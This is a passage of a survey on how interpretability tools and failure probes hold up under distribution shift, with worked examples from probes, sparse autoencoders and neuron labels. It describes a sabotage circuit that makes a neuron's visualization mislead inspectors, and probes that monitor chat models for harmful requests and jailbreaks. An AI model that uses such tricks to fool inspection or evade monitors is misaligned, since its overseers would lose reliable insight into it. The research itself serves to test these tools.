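However, balancing the labels doesn't remove every cue. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe with no information about truth could still be right 70% of the time by predicting that the added word is accurate when "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one. Bhandari and colleagues used nonlinear probes, which can learn such combinations. The two kinds of probe also use activations from different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

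Other recent results depend heavily on the model and the subject. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. When moved to a new dataset, the probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over this baseline, while those for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the baseline on average. By contrast, Bhandari and colleagues found that Gemma's probe transferred well to HaluEval. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer in both directions between school-level and olympiad mathematics problems, with the transferred probes outperforming all of that paper's baselines. Since both sets cover mathematics, the shift was mainly in difficulty.

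### A detector based on frequencies

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) used activations from five points in an image classifier instead of one. The detector treats the activations at each point as a signal and separates it into slow and fast variations. It also computes simple statistics, such as the mean and variance. A small network then uses the results from all five points to predict whether the classifier is wrong.

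One hypothesis is that a classifier's activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when it makes an error. Arunan measured this change in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and found an average of 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both groups. The difference is statistically significant, but if both groups are normally distributed, it corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54.

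The full detector had an average AUROC of 79.0% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. The runs differed only in their random seed. Two produced good detectors, with AUROCs of 90.9% and 96.2%, but the other scored 50.0%, which is no better than chance. The standard error of the average is 25.3/√3 = 14.6 points. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 63 points either side of the average, so it runs from 16% to the maximum of 100% and includes the scores of all the rival methods. Finding out how often training fails would take many more runs.

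The comparison with confidence is also doubtful. Softmax confidence scored 50.5%, no better than chance, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel reported 93% for the same task on CIFAR-10 with a different network. A gap that large suggests a fault in the test. The detector was also trained and tested on examples from the validation set, so its score could be inflated unless Arunan kept the training and test examples separate.

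The role of frequencies is uncertain. Arunan removed parts of the detector one at a time, using only the seed that had scored 90.9%. Removing the main frequency analysis raised the score to 95.8%, though this could be chance, given how much scores varied between runs. On a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the detector scored 51.9%. The reported results cover errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so they don't show whether the detector works under distribution shift.

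### Warnings before a robot fails

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for warnings that come before a failure in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They tested it on five simulated tasks, with 100 attempts under each condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successful attempts from 57 to 17.

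Mahato and Ren recorded activations at every step and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed attempts with the rectangle, the probe ranked the last 15 steps before the failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. As a baseline, they made small random changes to the image and measured how much the robot's chosen action varied. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

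The same probe scored 0.689 when the camera image shifted around instead. It had not been trained on this disturbance, so it can't have relied only on the black rectangle. Changing the image's colours caused no failures, so the probe had none to predict.

These figures probably overstate how well the probe would work on new attempts. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have relied partly on familiar scenes. It may also have learned to track elapsed time, which alone could identify the last 15 steps of failed attempts if many of them ended at the time limit.

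The probe also gave frequent warnings. With a threshold that 5% of steps on unaltered images exceeded, it averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images. The robot failed 43 of 100 such attempts, so some of these warnings may have been justified, but an operator would still be interrupted several times in a typical successful run.

The most important missing comparison is with a predictor given only the camera images. It might do as well as the probe, without using OpenVLA's activations, by detecting that the gripper is empty or that an object has fallen. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that, without this test, they can't say whether the activations add information that the images lack.

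## When explanations of neurons stop holding under a shift

A probe can predict a failure without showing what the activations represent. To find that out, researchers often label a neuron by the images or sentences that activate it most, as users of Deephys do. Because the label comes from one dataset, it can be wrong on another, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

### One neuron with several labels

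Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in BERT, a language model that summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most. The table shows their results for neuron 221.

| Source | Sentences searched | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They asked what a song means |
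| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | They began with a date and described an event |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character took out an object |

Anyone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have labelled this a neuron for songs.

To check that such patterns were not imaginary, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top set or a random one. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 top sets for neurons (80%), but in only 4 of 29 random sets (14%). They also found one in 27 of 33 top sets (82%) for random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of all the neurons. So a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the study's four datasets, though 25 sets is a small sample.

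Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, which differ so much that a linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations which one a sentence came from. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other. What they share may differ between datasets and need not be what the direction represents. Annotators also contributed, since some reported almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

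Some meanings did carry over between datasets. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with a common word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce almost no such pairs, so a few labels are stable, but a user with one dataset can't tell which.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely when a neuron promotes one particular next word and when the text comes from many sources. It accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

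### What weaker activations reveal

A neuron can also have several meanings within one dataset. If a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several unrelated concepts, an arrangement called superposition. The neuron's top examples may show only the concept that activates it most.

Even a unit designed to represent one concept can have a different meaning when it activates weakly than when it activates strongly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a feature from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on the vision model DINOv3. They generated images that activated the feature at increasing strengths. At low strengths, the images showed green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a visible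 ball. At high strengths, they consistently showed a tennis ball, and the surroundings varied more.

This is a single example, but *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes similar ones in text classification models. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another responded most to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise.

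Kang and colleagues found that distribution shifts often weaken activations, which makes this problem worse. If a shift moves a feature from its strong range to its weak one, a label based on the top images describes the wrong range. A user who had labelled the feature "tennis ball" would not expect it to be active for an empty football pitch.

### Images made to excite a neuron

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a neuron, instead of searching a dataset for one. Neuhaus and colleagues did this for combinations of neurons. The technique does not depend on one set of photographs, but the generated image looks unlike any photograph, so it is itself an OOD input.

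Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualization can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They added a small circuit to the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1. It contains a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image, and combines it with existing neurons for feathers and doughnuts:

B = ReLU(doughnut − kE)

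C = ReLU(feather − k(1 − E))

new neuron = B + C

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of feathers gives activations of 8 for feathers and 1 for doughnuts. Then B is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and C is 8, so the new neuron responds to feathers. For a generated image, E is 0, which turns C off and makes the new neuron copy the doughnut neuron. The new neuron's visualization therefore shows a doughnut, although it does not respond to doughnuts in photographs.

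Replacing every neuron in the last layer this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a second method gave all 512 neurons in one layer nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy. The method worked because generated images usually cause much larger activations than photographs.

These networks were sabotaged, so a test on an ordinary one is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class in an unmodified InceptionV1 and compared the activations it produced, layer by layer, with those of real photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same class have a similarity of 1, and photographs of different classes have a similarity of 0. The similarity between generated images and photographs of the same class was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

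Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what visualization can guarantee. Suppose two neurons depend on one input between 0 and 1, and both have their lowest activation, 0, at input 0 and their highest, 1, at input 1. One rises to almost 1 immediately, and the other stays near 0 until the end. At input 0.5, one activation is almost 1 and the other is almost 0. No rule based only on the extremes can predict both activations correctly, and guessing an activation of 0.5 is as good as any such rule. The researchers proved a similar result for neural networks in general.

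Visualizations can still be useful despite a worst-case proof. Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs to confirm what their generated images suggested. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use visualization for finding hypotheses, not confirming them.

### Simplified models that work only on familiar data

Researchers also explain networks by simplifying them, for example by keeping only the directions in which activations vary most. If the simplified model gives the same answers as the original, it seems reasonable to study it instead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answers still match under a distribution shift.

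Two-layer Transformers were trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

An attention head finds the matching bracket by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to find the main directions of variation in the second layer's queries and keys, then discarded the rest. The simplified model kept only four of the 32 dimensions. It made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but their predictions differed considerably on new arrangements, which the original handled almost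 perfectly.

A different simplification, which forced the head to put all its attention on the best-matching position, had the opposite fault. The simplified model stayed close to the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A developer relying on it would have missed some of the original model's failures, whereas the earlier simplification would have led them to expect failures that didn't happen.

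The problem also appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the code. For repeated names, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, perhaps because other clues in real code help predict a bracket.

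A likely reason for the divergence is that a direction that accounts for little of the variation in familiar data can still be essential for unfamiliar data. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

### Separating mixed neurons

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo superposition. An encoder converts a layer's activations into the strengths of many features, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

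strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + … + a constant.

The set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and dictionary to rebuild the activations accurately while using few features at a time.

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents a ball as (1, 0), a court as (0, 1) and a dog as (0.7, 0.7), so the first neuron responds to both balls and dogs. If the activations are (1.4, 1.4), the autoencoder could explain them as a dog at strength 2, or as a ball and a court at strength 1.4 each. It should choose the dog, which needs only one feature. That choice is usually right if balls and courts rarely appear together in the training data, but it would be wrong after a shift to tennis photographs.

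Sparse features seem easier to interpret than neurons. Zhou and colleagues generated images for 100 of each and asked GPT-5.4 to rate how clearly the images shared a concept. It gave passing scores to 74% of the features and 28% of the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, found that 82% of the features it studied had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so inspecting single neurons would not have revealed them.

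A network doesn't necessarily use the features that people can interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test.

### When a shift rotates the activations

The directions in a dictionary learned from familiar data may also no longer match the model's activations after a shift. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the faithfulness gap, defined as the distance between the dictionary's main directions and the directions in which the model's activations are largest on the new data.

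Suppose a layer has two neurons, and before the shift all activations lie along the first neuron's axis, for example at (2, 0). The dictionary can represent them with the single direction (1, 0). After the shift, the activations lie along a line 30 degrees away, for example at (1.73, 1). The dictionary can rebuild only (1.73, 0), so it loses the second neuron's contribution, which is a quarter of the squared length.

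For two lines at an angle θ, the faithfulness gap is √2 × sin θ. Here it is 0.71, and at a right angle it would reach its maximum of 1.41. With more dimensions, a projection matrix describes each set of directions, and the gap is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' entries. Lim and colleagues proved that a larger gap raises the minimum loss when activations are projected onto the dictionary's main directions.

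Their fix, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE), has two steps:

1. It rotates the dictionary onto the main directions of the new activations, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (0.87, 0.5).
2. It adjusts the individual directions to rebuild the new activations more accurately, with a penalty for moving far from the rotated dictionary.

The encoder does not change, so each input activates the same features at the same strengths. GAE needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data and took under three seconds on each of the two main models.

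The researchers tested it on web text newer than the models' training data, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to cause hallucinations. The table shows the normalized drop in the score for the model's prediction when they removed the 32 most important features. A larger drop suggests that the features capture more of what the model uses. These results are for transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that predicts a layer's output from its input.

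| Model and new data | Original dictionary | Best retrained rival | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, newer web text | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, hallucination prompts | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, newer web text | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B, hallucination prompts | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

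GAE did best in every row, though often by a small margin over the other methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, it raised the result only from 0.789 to 0.794.

It is less clear that the faithfulness gap explains these gains. On GPT-2 with hallucination prompts, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but also lowered the score in the table from 0.74 to 0.44. The second step alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Both steps together gave a gap of 1.59 and a score of 0.96. So a small gap doesn't make an explanation faithful. Rotation helps as a starting point, but fitting the new activations seems to matter more.

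Old labels may not apply after GAE either, because a feature's meaning and effects can change when its direction does, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. GAE also keeps the encoder fixed, so it can't activate a feature that doesn't respond to the new data.

### Whether sparse features make better probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they translated the text into French. The feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English.

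The researchers compared two kinds of probes on the language model Gemma-2-9B, using eight tasks with covariate shifts such as translated text, altered names and harder grammar questions. Probes on ordinary activations did better on average than probes built on a few interpretable features, which the researchers had hoped would generalize better by ignoring misleading cues.

The relevant features themselves often failed to generalize, and misleading features were not the main reason for the drop in AUROC. When another language model ranked the features by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, AUROC rose by just 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than it had fallen under the shift.

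Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They used probes to detect harmful requests to a chat model. The OOD test used new sources of requests and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. Probes on about 20 sparse features were nearly perfect on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones.

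The team also trained linear probes on activations that the autoencoder had reconstructed. Their AUROC was lower than that of probes on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and 0.048 on OOD data. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed, much as Friedman and colleagues' simplified models had.

Sparse features did help the team find a flaw in their training data. One feature responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless examples. The team removed this cue before training any probes, so the ordinary probe's excellent score is partly due to the sparse features. Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse features to find similar flaws, but then found the same flaws with ordinary probes.

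Later results are more mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that classifiers built on sparse features were more accurate on OOD images than those built on the original activations, except with a ResNet. The autoencoders were first trained on ImageNet, which may have made ImageNet's classes easier to learn. The choice of baseline also matters. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

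*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replies that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, such as the ball and court in the earlier example, when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. The paper argues for improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them. This is a fair objection to relying on linear probes everywhere, but it doesn't show that current sparse autoencoders would be better than linear probes at recognising harmful requests.

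### Checks for an explanation

These failures suggest several checks to run before relying on a neuron's label under a shift. Most of these checks require examples from the new data, but not correct answers for them.

- Find the top examples in several datasets, including the new one, and compare them with random examples and random directions. The song label for BERT's neuron 221 would fail this check.
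- Look at weak and moderate activations too. Otherwise a feature that also responds to courts may get the label "tennis ball".
- Confirm any label that comes from a generated image on real inputs, because a doughnut in the visualization may belong to a neuron that responds to feathers.
- Change the form of an input but keep its meaning. The "living room" feature fails when the language changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases to test whether features stay active.
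- Remove the neuron or feature on the new data and measure the effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, warn that features with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects.
- Compare any simplified or rebuilt version of the model with the original on the new data, since both Friedman and colleagues and the DeepMind team found larger losses there than on familiar data.
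- Train the sparse autoencoder again from a different random start. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the features with the largest effects often depended on the random seed, so passing the removal test once is not enough.
- Test whether an ordinary linear probe does the same job, as it did for harmful requests.
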